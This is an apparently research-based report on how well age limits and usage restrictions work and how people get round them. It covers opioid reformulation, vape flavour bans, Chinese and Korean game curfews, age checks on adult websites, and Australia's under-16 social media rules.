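But the number of deaths doesn't show how many people switched. In a hypothetical state, 1,000 people misuse OxyContin and 2 of them die each year. After the pill changes, 900 stop misusing opioids and 100 switch to heroin, which kills 2% of its users a year. Deaths stay at 2 a year, so heroin deaths can fully replace OxyContin deaths even when opioid misuse falls by 90%.

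Most of the people in these studies were adults, and many were already dependent on opioids. Someone in withdrawal has a strong reason to find another opioid quickly, but a 16-year-old who has never taken one does not, and may find a pill that is hard to crush less tempting to try. Both studies covered the years just after the change, when nearly all the deaths would have been among people who were already using. Any benefit from fewer people starting would have appeared later. The results are therefore a serious warning about cutting off dependent users, but a poor guide to what happens when a rule keeps beginners from starting.

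### Closeness, dependence and danger

Switching was fastest where the replacement was almost identical to the restricted product. In early 2020 the federal government barred most flavours from vapes that use cartridges but not from disposable ones, and adolescents quickly switched to disposables, according to Cheng and colleagues. Cannabis is a much less exact replacement for beer, because it has a different effect and, for teenagers in the 1980s, came from a different seller. This may be one reason why the estimates for that pair are less consistent.

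A government can reduce switching by restricting the nearest replacements at the same time. Massachusetts banned flavours in all tobacco products, including menthol cigarettes, and had one of the largest falls in vaping among young adults, at 12.8 points in 2023. The American tobacco age of 21 covers both cigarettes and vapes, so a teenager gains no legal advantage by switching between them.

In Cheng and colleagues' results, the rise in smoking among high school students was clear in 2021 but not in 2023, and dependence may explain why. Nearly everyone who was in high school in 2019, at the peak of teenage vaping, had left by 2023. If the students who took up cigarettes were mostly those already dependent on nicotine, the effect would have faded as they left. The estimates are too imprecise to confirm this, and the pandemic also disrupted those years.

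The more dangerous the replacement, the less switching it takes to cancel out a restriction's benefits. Heroin, like the bootleg spirits of Prohibition, came from an illegal market, where nobody checked its strength or purity.

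## Limiting hours instead of access: game curfews in South Korea and China

The age limits described so far were meant to keep minors away from a product altogether. South Korea and China let minors play online games but limited the hours. Children can obey such a limit without playing less, by moving their play to permitted hours. Being allowed some play also gives them a reason to keep an account in their own name, where the company can recognise them as minors, although that reason weakens as the permitted time shrinks.

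| Rule | In force | Ages | When minors could play | Most play in an ordinary week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's shutdown law | November 2011 to 2021 | Under 16 | 6 a.m. to midnight | 126 hours |
| China's first time limit | November 2019 to August 2021 | Under 18 | 1.5 hours a day, between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. | 10.5 hours |
| China's tighter limit | From September 2021 | Under 18 | 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays | 3 hours |

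The Korean law covered online games on computers but not games on phones. Both Chinese rules allowed some extra time on public holidays. The regulator published the tighter rule on 30 August 2021, and companies had two days to prepare for it, according to Xiao's *People's Republic of China Legal Update*.

### Identity numbers, face scans and borrowed accounts

The Chinese rules make game companies responsible for enforcement. Players must register with their real name and official identity number, which the company checks and uses to work out their age. The company then tracks the time played on each minor's account and logs the player out when the allowance runs out. Some companies, including Tencent, one of the country's largest, also scan players' faces.

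These checks identify the account holder, who may not be the person playing. In 2021, a player using a 60-year-old's profile made a very difficult move in an online game at 3 a.m. on a Monday. Users of the Chinese social network Weibo concluded that a child had taken a relative's phone. Tencent replied that the profile had passed 17 face checks that year, but it could not establish who had been playing (Fortune, 2021).

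Some children evade curfews by borrowing accounts, and some adults help them. In *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that grandparents may freely hand over their phones. They also mention children who register with a parent's identity card, trick a relative into the face scan, or buy an account. Some South Korean children evaded the earlier curfew by using other people's identity numbers.

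Children can also switch to games that the rules don't cover, such as offline games, or to small companies that don't check ages.

### Three minutes a day in South Korea

*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (2018) used a national survey of Korean adolescents from 2011 to 2015. It compared about 142,000 respondents aged 15 or under, whom the law covered, with about 102,000 aged 16 or over (a difference-in-differences design). The younger group's daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes in 2012 and 3.2 minutes in 2013, relative to the older group's. The estimates for 2014 (1.1 minutes less) and 2015 (2.2 minutes more) were not statistically significant. The law had no measurable effect on internet addiction or hours of sleep.

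These are averages over all adolescents, most of whom were probably not playing at 1 a.m. If one in 20 played for an hour after midnight and the law stopped all of it, average use would fall by three minutes. The 2012 figure could therefore reflect a nearly complete success with a small group or a slight effect on a large one. The survey also measured all internet use, so a teenager who made up the time by playing earlier in the evening or watching videos after midnight would report the same total as before.

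The lack of any change in sleep is more discouraging, because sleep is the outcome a midnight curfew is most likely to change. But averaging dilutes any effect on sleep too.

The early fall in internet use was larger and lasted longer among girls and among students who had low grades or exercised little. The overall fall may have faded because teenagers moved to phone games. Smartphones could also have distorted the comparison if older teenagers got them sooner than younger ones.

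### China's 2019 rule in seven billion hours of play

The Korean study relied on teenagers' own estimates of their internet use. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) instead used automatic play records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records cover 7.04 billion hours of play in China on about 2.4 billion player profiles, from 11 weeks before the November 2019 rule to 11 weeks after it. The paper defines heavy play as at least four hours a day on at least six days of the week.

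After the rule, the share of profiles with heavy play in a given week rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high as before. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance that only a twofold difference in the odds would matter in practice, and heavy play increased even more in Belgium, Poland and Russia over the same weeks, so they do not conclude that the rule backfired.

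They also followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks, including any that later appeared to connect from abroad, as they would through a VPN. Those players did not cut down on heavy play either. In the same comparison around September 2021, when the tighter rule began, the share of profiles playing heavily rose from 0.44% to 0.59%.

The main weakness is that Unity's records don't include players' ages. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2020. If the same was true of Unity's games, total play would have fallen by just 6.4% even if every minor had stopped playing. Average play rose by 7% between the two periods for reasons that nobody has identified, so a fall of that size could easily go unnoticed.

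The test for heavy play was even harder to pass. Even if every minor who played heavily had stopped, the odds of heavy play could have halved only if minors made up about half of all heavy players. Their true share may have been above Tencent's figure of 6.4%, because that figure dates from ten months after the rule began and misses children on borrowed accounts, but it was probably far below half.

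Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in heavy play among minors could have been hidden by a rise among adults, but they think the most plausible explanation is that the policy didn't work. The data are good evidence that heavy play did not drop overall, but only weak evidence about minors.

Unity's customers are also mostly small developers, while the largest companies reported that they were complying. If children left Tencent's games for those of small companies that didn't check ages, Unity's records would show the extra play in the small companies' games but not the drop in Tencent's. New accounts, which Unity counts whenever someone opens a game that is new to their device, fell from about 127 million a week to 119 million, which is some evidence against a large shift of this kind. But an increase among minors could have been too small to notice, and a child who borrows a parent's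 existing account doesn't need a new one.

### Minors' accounts and minors' play after 2021

Tencent reported that the time minors spent on its games in China fell by 92% in a year, to 0.7% of total playing time in July 2022. The legal allowance fell by only 71%, from 10.5 hours a week to 3, which means many children must have stopped using their own accounts or hardly used them. Tencent's figure does not show how many of them stopped playing.

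Even a large shift of minors' play to adults' accounts would be hard to detect. If minors' accounts had made up 6% of play and a third of that time moved to their parents' accounts, play on adult accounts would have risen by about 2%. Ordinary changes in the popularity of games could easily hide that.

Children reported much smaller falls. In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025), 2,715 pupils aged about 11 on average said their play had dropped from 60 minutes a day to 44, or by 28%. Yang and colleagues surveyed 459 rural adolescents three times over a year. Weekly play on phones fell from 3.5 hours to 2.6 among those with high scores for smartphone addiction, and from 2.7 to 2.4 among the others. But the study had no comparison group, and its first survey began in September 2021, when the tighter rule was already in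 force.

The games industry's own 2022 report drew on family interviews, thousands of questionnaires and feedback from game companies, according to Chen (2022), in *Restriction prevents gaming addiction among minors, report says*. It found that the share of minors who played for less than three hours a week, or not at all, rose from 68% to 75%, so about a quarter still played for at least as long as the rule allowed.

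The pupils' answers in the 2025 paper are hard to reconcile. It reports that 93.6% of them complied with the three-hour weekly limit, but average play was 44 minutes a day, or about five hours a week. Even if every compliant pupil had played the full three hours, the other 6.4% would have had to play for about five hours a day to produce that average. Zhou and colleagues say that the reported time may include offline games, which would be legal. Some pupils may also have hidden their use of borrowed accounts, particularly if they heard about the survey from their teachers.

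Estimates of how many children borrow accounts vary widely. In an earlier paper from the same team, *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (2024), Zhou, Liao and colleagues studied 430 children who had played online games for at least two hours a day before the 2021 rule. Three months after the rule began, 14% said they used a family member's identity when a game was blocked, and 3% rented accounts. Children in rural areas and those who had played most were more likely to break the rule.

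Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, objected that all 430 pupils, roughly one in six of those surveyed, had already been breaking the 2019 limit of 1.5 hours a day, so their behaviour is weak evidence about other children. The criticism is fair, and it also suggests that the first limit had been easy to get round.

Among these heavy players, 105 said they did not feel restricted by the new rule, but only 20 of those admitted to renting an account or using a relative's identity. Some of the other 85 may have lost interest in games or switched to ones the rule didn't cover. That is unlikely to explain all of them, so 14% is probably too low for this group.

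Other surveys put the figure higher. The working-paper version of Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts. The Cato Institute's *Video Games* cites a survey in which 77% of minors had registered for games under someone else's identity. These figures may partly measure different things, since a child who once registered with a parent's card may not use that account every week. None of these surveys reports the hours played on borrowed accounts, which we would need to correct Tencent's figure.

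### A comparison with students just over 18

Wang (2026) has the best evidence on the 2021 rule because it compares high school students under 18 with those aged 18 or 19, whom the rule didn't cover, using a national survey from 2020 and 2022. In the working paper, the rule cut minors' internet use by 56 minutes a day, from an average of 259. The share who played any games fell by 10–11 percentage points, from 58%, and the share who played daily by 8–9 points, from 24%. The survey covered games on any account, so if students answered honestly, it should include play on borrowed accounts, which is hidden in Tencent's records.

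The fall in internet use is surprisingly large. If all of it came from the 58% who played games, they cut about 97 minutes a day on average, more than the 90 minutes the 2019 rule had allowed. Perhaps many had been exceeding the old limit. The pandemic may also have affected the two age groups differently. Wang can't check whether the two groups' gaming had followed the same trend before the rule, because the survey first asked about games in 2020.

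Eighteen-year-olds at boarding schools also played less each day, perhaps because their younger classmates could no longer join them. If so, the rule affected part of the comparison group, and the estimates are too small.

The effect on internet use was larger in households of up to four people, at 89 minutes a day, than in bigger households, where it was not statistically significant. Wang suggests that small families may supervise their children more closely, or that the children may have fewer relatives to borrow an account from. Income and local internet coverage made little difference.

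It is less clear what children did instead of playing. In the 2024 survey by Zhou and colleagues, 59% of heavy players said they watched short videos when they wanted to play but couldn't, and 23% said they played other games without limits. The researchers conclude that the rule increased short-video use, but they didn't ask how much the children had watched before it, and many were probably watching short videos already. Wang found no significant change in short-video use among high school students, although younger children's use may have changed.

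The Chinese government limited minors' gaming hours to protect their physical and mental health, but Wang found no clear improvement in study time, grades or physical health, and some signs of lower mental well-being. Sleep fell by about three minutes a night.

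## Getting round online age checks: adult websites

Children in China have to log in to play online games, so the company has an account to check. The big adult video sites are free, and until recently visitors could watch without an account after ticking a box to say they were 18. On 1 January 2023 Louisiana began to require a real check, such as an identity document, a credit card or a face scan. Most of the other 24 state laws closely follow the wording of Louisiana's law.

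The laws apply to websites rather than their visitors, and Louisiana can seek up to $5,000 for each day that a site breaks the rules. Most of the laws apply only where at least a third of a site's content is pornographic, so they leave out social media, which is a large gap. In a 2023 survey that Brown and colleagues cite, 44% of the American teenagers who looked at pornography on purpose did so weekly on adult websites, and 38% did so weekly on social media.

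### How the websites responded

Pornhub, whose owner Aylo is based in Canada, blocks visitors in all of these states except Louisiana, where it uses an outside company to check ages, and Ohio, where it argues that the law doesn't apply to it. Some other sites added age checks. XVideos and XNXX, the two big competitors that ignored the laws, have the same Czech owner. Brown and colleagues suggest that this owner was relying on doubts about whether a state could sue a foreign company, and on a 1997 Supreme Court ruling against earlier limits on online content. The second reason became much weaker in June 2025, when the Court upheld the Texas law. Florida has since sued both sites.

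Sites also have a commercial reason to ignore the laws, because age checks drive visitors away. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 1,635 adults had to complete an age check before seeing R-rated material. Of those who only had to tick a box, 99% did so, compared with 23–27% of those who had to provide government identification. The Free Speech Coalition's *About Age Verification Data* reports that 6% of visitors to one large adult site attempted its check, and that half of those succeeded. The coalition is the adult industry's trade body and fought the Texas law in court, so its figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the experiment.

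Most adult sites seem not to check visitors' ages. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* describes an automated scan of a million leading websites in August 2025, which looked for software from 30 companies that sell age checks. Among sites that label themselves as adult, it found the software on 13.7% of those it visited from Georgia and 14.8% from Texas. These are minimum figures, because the scan could miss a check that appears only at login and would find no check on a site that blocks the whole state. They also give small and large sites equal weight, so they don't show how much viewing the laws affected.

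### Where 100 hours of viewing went

Brown and colleagues can answer that question because they measured time. They used data from about 550,000 devices belonging to volunteers who installed tracking software from the research company Comscore. The software also records visits made through a VPN. The study covers 2022 to 2024 and the laws of 15 states, where restrictions began at different times between January 2023 and November 2024.

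The table shows average weekly minutes per device on the 25 most used adult sites, before the restrictions and in the second month after them. Changes are relative to states that Pornhub had not blocked at the time. The figures after the restrictions, and the split between Pornhub and the other restricted sites, were calculated by subtraction from the study's estimates.

| Sites | Before | Change | After |
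|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | −0.76 | 0.64 |
| Other sites that restricted access | 0.99 | −0.22 | 0.77 |
| XVideos, XNXX and others that did not | 2.29 | +0.49 | 2.78 |
| All 25 sites | 4.68 | −0.49 | 4.19 |

Brown and colleagues restate this in terms of 100 hours of earlier viewing. About 50 hours took place on sites that never restricted access (untouched access, in this report's terms). Another 30 continued on the restricted sites, which they attribute to VPNs (evasion). About 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws (supplier switching), and 10 stopped (net reduction).

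The 30-hour figure is the least certain. Comscore doesn't record whether a VPN is on, so the researchers counted all remaining time on restricted sites as evasion. That assumption is fairly safe for Pornhub. Some people may have opened the page announcing the block and left, but such visits should have declined as users learned of the block, and the remaining time hardly changed after the first week.

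Treating the remaining viewing as VPN use is less safe for the other restricted sites, which lost only about a fifth of their viewing and account for roughly 16 of the 30 hours. Adults could pass the age check on some of these sites and keep watching legally. The study counts this time as evasion too. Its stated reason is that Pornhub had the vast majority of viewing on restricted sites, but its own figures put Pornhub's share at 59%. The researchers also classified sites partly by testing them in May 2026, well over a year after the data end. If a site began to comply in the meantime, its earlier visitors would be wrongly counted as VPN users. The researchers say most sites restricted access around the time the laws began, which limits this problem. VPN use probably accounts for between 14 and 30 hours.

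None of this affects the estimate that 10 hours of viewing stopped, because it comes from total time on all 25 sites. The researchers also found no shift to smaller sites, although they tracked more than 200,000. Some of the 10 hours may have gone to adult material on social media. Time on TikTok and Reddit appeared to rise, but the estimates are imprecise, and the estimated changes for the three social networks checked add up to less than half of the viewing that stopped.

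Two-thirds of the devices in the study never opened an adult site. The heaviest-using ninth averaged 37 minutes a week and accounted for about 95% of all viewing. The division into 50, 30, 10 and 10 therefore describes habitual users. The totals would barely change if many occasional viewers stopped altogether.

### What searches and visits miss

Three other studies of the same laws used search or traffic data instead. Lang and colleagues found that three months after the laws began, Google searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs had risen by 23.6%. These results held up across thousands of versions of the analysis.

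In Brown and colleagues' data, time on Pornhub fell by 54% and time on XVideos rose by 33%. But Pornhub started out larger, so it lost 0.76 minutes a week while XVideos gained only 0.32. Google's relative figures don't reflect this difference in size, so they can easily be misread as showing that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to a rival.

Searching for a site is also different from watching it. Someone who has typed Pornhub's address for years never appears in the data, but may search for an alternative once the site is blocked. That search looks like new demand, even if the person watches the same amount or less. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, that people can reach sites without searching and that the data don't show users' ages. A VPN can also move a Texan's searches into another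 state's figures. If that state is used for comparison, the fall in Texas looks too large.

The published paper checked searches against estimates of website traffic from 2020 to 2025 and found that the two moved closely together. This supports using searches to track broad trends, but it is weaker support for using them in the weeks after a block, when people have unusual reasons to search.

Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, tracked weekly searches over a longer period. Searches for "VPN" rose by about 47% in the week of a block, then declined, and the rise was no longer clear after about 20 weeks. Searches for free pornography rose by about 30% and stayed roughly 25% higher.

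VPN searches may have declined because people gave up, or because they had found a VPN and no longer needed to search. The viewing data can't show which, because they end eight weeks after each block. The lasting rise in the other search might not reflect more viewing, since people who used to search for Pornhub by name may now use a general phrase every time.

Brown and colleagues describe two more studies. Spencer's *Age Verification Laws, Firm Responses, and Porn Consumption* (2025) also used Google data and also found fewer searches for sites that complied and more for their rivals. *Are You 18?* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used website traffic in five states with the laws and ten without. It found that visits shifted to sites that ignored the laws and total visits to 24 popular sites fell.

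Traffic is a closer measure of viewing than searches are, but it includes visits that end at an age check. After a block, one person may try six sites and watch on one, so visits can rise at sites where nobody watches anything, and total visits can hold up while viewing falls. Because the count covers only 24 sites, a move to smaller ones could also look like a fall in use, though Brown and colleagues' wider tracking suggests that this hardly happened.

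### When harm would fall

The laws left 50 hours untouched, so whether they reduced harm depends only on the other 50. If each of those hours originally did one unit of harm, the total was 50 units. Afterwards, 30 hours continue on the same sites, 10 stop, and 10 move to sites where each hour does *h* units, so the total becomes 30 + 10*h*. Harm therefore falls only if *h* is below 2, meaning that the hours that moved are less than twice as harmful as before.

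The 30 hours do the same harm before and after, so whether they really involve VPNs doesn't affect the threshold. The threshold is 1 plus the ratio of hours stopped to hours moved. Across all adult sites, about 0.3 to 0.7 minutes of viewing a week stopped, allowing for the margin of error, and 0.47 minutes moved to XVideos and XNXX. The threshold could therefore be between about 1.6 and 2.5.

It is also sensitive to the assumption that a VPN makes viewing no worse. If each hour of viewing through a VPN does *v* units of harm, the condition becomes 30*v* + 10*h* < 50. With *v* at 1.1, *h* has to be below 1.7. With *v* at about 1.33, the laws reduce harm only if the sites people moved to are less harmful than the ones they left. Ford warns that many free VPNs carry malware or leak users' data, so *v* may be above 1 for people who installed one because of the laws. But legislators had a different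 kind of harm in mind, and adding the two together requires a judgement about how bad each is.

Nobody has measured *h*. Pornhub deleted all videos from unverified uploaders after a 2020 newspaper article about child abuse material on the site, so an hour on another site might well be worse than an hour on Pornhub. But almost all the viewing that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already among the most popular sites, so these data give little support to the common fear that the laws push people to obscure sites.

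The break-even calculation ignores what adults lose, which is the focus of Ford's analysis. On Ford's figures, about 4 minors view pornography for every 100 adults who do. If a law deterred the same share of each group, the harm avoided per minor would have to be 25 times the benefit lost per adult for the law to break even. Ford lowers this to 20 times to allow for VPNs. That adjustment seems to go in the wrong direction, because a group that uses VPNs more is deterred less. Ford's ratio of 1.25 matches VPN use of 40% among young adults divided by 32% among all adults. If VPN users escape the law and everyone else is deterred, those rates raise the requirement to about 28 times.

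That correction strengthens Ford's case, but a larger problem is that the framework counts every deterred adult as a loss caused by the law, although the law lets adults watch once they prove their age. Much of the loss comes from Pornhub's decision to block everyone. Adults would lose less in a state where the main sites checked ages instead, though Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests that many would still leave at the age check.

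### Britain and the rest of Europe

Since 25 July 2025 the United Kingdom has required adult sites to use what its regulator, Ofcom, calls highly effective age checks. Unlike the American states, it has a single regulator enforcing the rule nationwide. XVideos and XNXX, which ignored the American laws, do check ages in Britain, so whether a site complies depends partly on who enforces the rule.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found checks on all ten of the most popular adult sites and on 64 of the top 100 by June 2026, up from 41 in August 2025. Another ten blocked British visitors, and 26 still showed pornography without a check. Coverage was around 90% among the sites with the most traffic, but 25% or lower among those with the least. Traffic fell sharply at many sites that added checks and rose at some without them. Ofcom has issued fines for failing to comply, including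 one of £1 million to a company that runs 18 adult sites, according to Coda Story's *The global battle to age gate the internet*.

Far fewer sites check ages elsewhere in Europe. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) examined 154 of the most visited adult sites from inside four countries.

| Country | Sites with an age check, of 154 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 |
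| France | 38 |
| Germany | 7 |
| Italy | 4 |

Germany's figure is low even though, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, the country has had a comparable legal duty since 2002. A legal duty does very little if sites don't expect a regulator to enforce it. The British share is lower here than in Ofcom's count because the 154 sites are the leading sites from all four countries, including some that few people in Britain visit.

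Estimates of the fall in British traffic range widely. The BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* gives the company's own figure. It also reports Ofcom's finding that visits to pornography sites in general fell by almost a third in three months. The Independent reports Ofcom figures showing that Pornhub's British visitors fell 13%, from 11.3 million in August 2024 to 9.8 million in August 2025. A monthly total of visitors probably includes people who opened the site once, saw the age check and left, so it would fall much less than viewing did.

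As the BBC notes, VPN users may explain part of the fall, since they appear to be abroad. If Brown and colleagues had been unable to track anyone who used a VPN in their American data, they could have reported a fall in viewing hours of up to 40% instead of 10%. British viewing could therefore have fallen by much less than the drop of almost a third in visits. Most of these visitors are also adults, who can continue once they pass a check.

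### From adults to minors

Brown and colleagues had only adult participants, so they looked for indirect evidence about minors. Viewing fell less among 18- to 24-year-olds than among people aged 25 to 44, apparently because the younger group made more use of VPNs. But on home computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, which could mean that children did some of the earlier viewing. The two results conflict, and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive. Both are also only moderately strong statistically (*p* = 0.045 and 0.026), and the study compared many subgroups, so chance could have produced either.

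Some parts of the division should apply to minors better than others. Sites with no check are open to minors as well as adults, so a good deal of minors' viewing was probably unaffected by the laws too. The VPN share is much harder to apply to minors, because their VPN use depends on skill, money and how closely a parent controls the phone. Minors who had only looked once or twice may also be easier to deter than the habitual users who dominate the American data.

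Direct evidence on children comes from Britain. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14, for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these children, 54 (8%) opened a pornography site. About half of the 54 visited only sites with age checks, and the other half, 4% of the sample, visited at least one without. Of the 257 sites they opened, 121 had no check. Nearly two-thirds of visits lasted under ten seconds, and most of the 54 tried more than one site. Ofcom interprets this as children moving quickly between sites to find one that would let them in.

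The results look worse when measured in hours instead of number of children, because one child accounted for more than half of all the time spent on these sites and used only sites that had no check. Ofcom left this child out of its averages, which is reasonable for describing a typical child. But as with the American adults, very few people account for most of the use, so a rule can turn away many casual visitors and leave the total hours almost unchanged.

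The study can't show how much children's viewing fell. An earlier round took place before the July 2025 rules, but Ofcom has since changed its recruitment and checks and advises against comparing the two. Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. In the first round, one boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and visited no other pornography site. In the second, when he was 14, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one without an age check. Five children are too few to represent the country, and they were older by the second round. Still, their records show that a site's age check can work while a child continues to reach pornography on other sites.

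VPN use appears to be less common among British children than the American results might suggest. In a separate Ofcom survey, 5% of children said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Greenberg reports that the charity Childnet saw no marked rise in children's VPN use after the checks began, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) finds a significant rise among adults in some countries but no similar evidence for children. Children may not admit to using VPNs, and Ofcom's tracking can't show how many do, because turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switches the tracker off.

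Aylo has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft to have devices confirm a user's age, so that websites don't have to. Brown and colleagues expect this to reduce evasion, since a phone would report the same age wherever its connection appeared to come from. People could still move to sites that ignore the signal, which is the route Ofcom could see British children taking.

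## When use depends on friends: Australia's under-16 social media rules

A social media account is worth little to a 14-year-old whose friends have all left, whereas the appeal of an adult website barely depends on whether anyone the viewer knows visits it. An age limit on social media could therefore work unusually well if enough of a class leaves that the rest lose their reason to stay. It could also fail badly, because a child who leaves alone loses touch with everyone who stayed.

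Australia was the first country to set a minimum age of 16 for social media, and surveys from the first six months found that most under-16s were still using the platforms. The two main possible explanations are that teenagers may refuse to leave until most of their friends do, and that the platforms may hardly have enforced the limit.

### A limit on accounts, not on watching

The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts, but doesn't list the steps. As Fraser and Griffiths explain in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of parliament, the bill left them to guidelines from eSafety, the regulator. eSafety told platforms to find and remove under-age accounts, to stop children from opening new ones, and not to rely only on the age users declare.

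In eSafety's view, the duty covers ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and games such as Roblox are exempt, and parents can't consent on behalf of a child under 16, as Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues note in *Why Bans Fail* (2026). Companies risk large fines, but children and parents face no penalties.

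The duty covers only accounts. If a 12-year-old watches YouTube without signing in, neither the child nor YouTube breaks any rule. Platforms could therefore comply fully while children under 16 still watch millions of hours of video.

### Fewer accounts, nearly as much use

eSafety surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, just before the rules and about three months after they began. The table gives the percentage who had their own account on each platform and the percentage who had used it in the past four weeks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

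| Platform | Account, before | Account, after | Used, before | Used, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2 | 23.3* | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| TikTok | 28.2 | 21.7* | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| Snapchat | 28.6 | 23.3* | 31.5 | 27.9* |
| Instagram | 21.6 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Facebook | 12.4 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| Any of the ten | 52.4 | 42.1* | 85.9 | 81.5* |

Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points and use by about four. YouTube largely determines the figures in the bottom row, because nearly three-quarters of the children still watched it and it doesn't require an account. Snapchat is much harder to use without an account, which is probably why its use fell along with account ownership. On TikTok, account ownership fell by 6.5 points but use by only 1.2, so many children who lost an account were probably watching as guests or on someone else's account.

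Individual children's answers show the same pattern. Of every 100 children, 13 had an account on at least one of the platforms before the rules but on none afterwards. Ten of those 13 still used at least one platform, and only 3 had stopped. Another 5 had gained an account.

Children used social media about as often as before. Around three in five used it at least daily in both surveys, although boys reported using it somewhat less often. The share using messaging services daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share playing online games daily rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Use of AI chatbots did not change measurably. More children used Pinterest (from 16.6% to 21.8%) and BeReal (from 0.2% to 2.2%), which were not on eSafety's list.

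Social media use hardly fell, so this may not be displacement, although it looks like it. Use of Reddit also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, as did use of Kick, from 0.2% to 1.1%, although the rules cover both. Some of the children had probably started secondary school between the two surveys, and many children get their first phone and join class group chats around then. eSafety says it can't yet tell a response to the rules from ordinary changes in what children use.

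Sleep, self-esteem and wellbeing did not change measurably either, which is unsurprising given that most children's habits stayed the same. Before the rules, 43.8% of the children expected them to have a bad effect on their lives. Three months in, 19.9% reported a bad effect, 11.5% a good one and 65.4% none.

### Why the estimates of use differ so much

A study in the medical journal *The BMJ* surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 at about the same times. According to its publisher, BMJ Group, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the rules began, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% said they used a fake account, and between 6% and 11% said they used a private browser window.

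Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds. It fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. Time spent per day fell only among 14- and 15-year-olds.

The rules don't cover the oldest group, so it can serve as a comparison. If daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds would have risen by 9 points without the rules, as it did in the oldest group, the rules cut it by 18 points, a large effect. If it would have stayed flat, they cut it by 9. But nobody has explained why daily use by older teenagers jumped so much in three months, so it's hard to say whether younger ones would have followed. The sample is also small. If the three age groups were about the same size, 9 points is about a dozen teenagers.

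The researchers concluded that there was little evidence that under-16s' use fell immediately. That conclusion is fair for the whole group, but 14- and 15-year-olds may have cut down without stopping. Such a change could easily go unnoticed in eSafety's average for ages 10 to 15.

In industry data reported in March 2026, only about one-fifth of under-16s used TikTok, and about one-fifth used Snapchat. Most of the gap between these figures and those above 80% comes from what each source counted. The figures above 80% include anyone who used any of ten platforms, even if only YouTube, whereas the industry figures cover each app separately. In eSafety's survey, 34.6% of children had used TikTok and 27.9% had used Snapchat, while 21.7% had their own TikTok account and 23.3% had their own Snapchat account.

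The rest of the gap probably comes from how companies collect such data. They often use parental-control software, which records the child's own phone but not a friend's phone or a family computer. Parents who install it are also likely to be stricter than average. Such data is better for detecting changes in use than levels of use, and here it agrees with the survey. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that teenagers' TikTok use fell by one percentage point in data published in August, almost the same as eSafety's 1.2.

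Reports also mix up which group a percentage refers to. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) describes seven in ten under-age children as still holding accounts, but in eSafety's matched survey 42.1% of all children did. Seven in ten is about right for children who had an account before the rules, since 52 in every 100 children had one then and 37 of those 52 still did.

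The number of accounts platforms have removed is the least informative measure. By June the government's total was more than 5 million, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). Meta said in August it had removed more than 750,000 from Facebook and Instagram.

Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15. Based on eSafety's percentages, they had about 680,000 recently used accounts on Facebook and Instagram before the rules (counting one per child on each platform) and about 610,000 three months later. Meta's total covers a longer period, but most of the accounts it removed must have been abandoned, spare or replaced, or have belonged to children under 10.

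### The tipping-point argument

Bursztyn and colleagues argue that the rules are failing because too few teenagers have left the platforms for others to want to follow. They surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and early April 2026. Among the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of the 16- to 18-year-olds. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older one, about 27% of its would-be users were staying off them.

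Some teenagers might have lied because they thought their use was illegal. The researchers therefore also used a randomised question, in which chance determines what each person is answering. They can't learn anything about a person from a single answer, but they can still calculate the share for the whole group. The result was 64.5%, almost the same as with the direct question.

The comparison with older teenagers is a bigger problem, because use rises with age anyway. It was 57% at 14, 68% at 15, 81% at 16, 87% at 17 and 91% at 18. The 13-point rise from 15 to 16, where the age limit falls, is only slightly larger than the 11-point rise from 14 to 15, when the rules apply at both ages. Much of the 27% could be an ordinary age difference.

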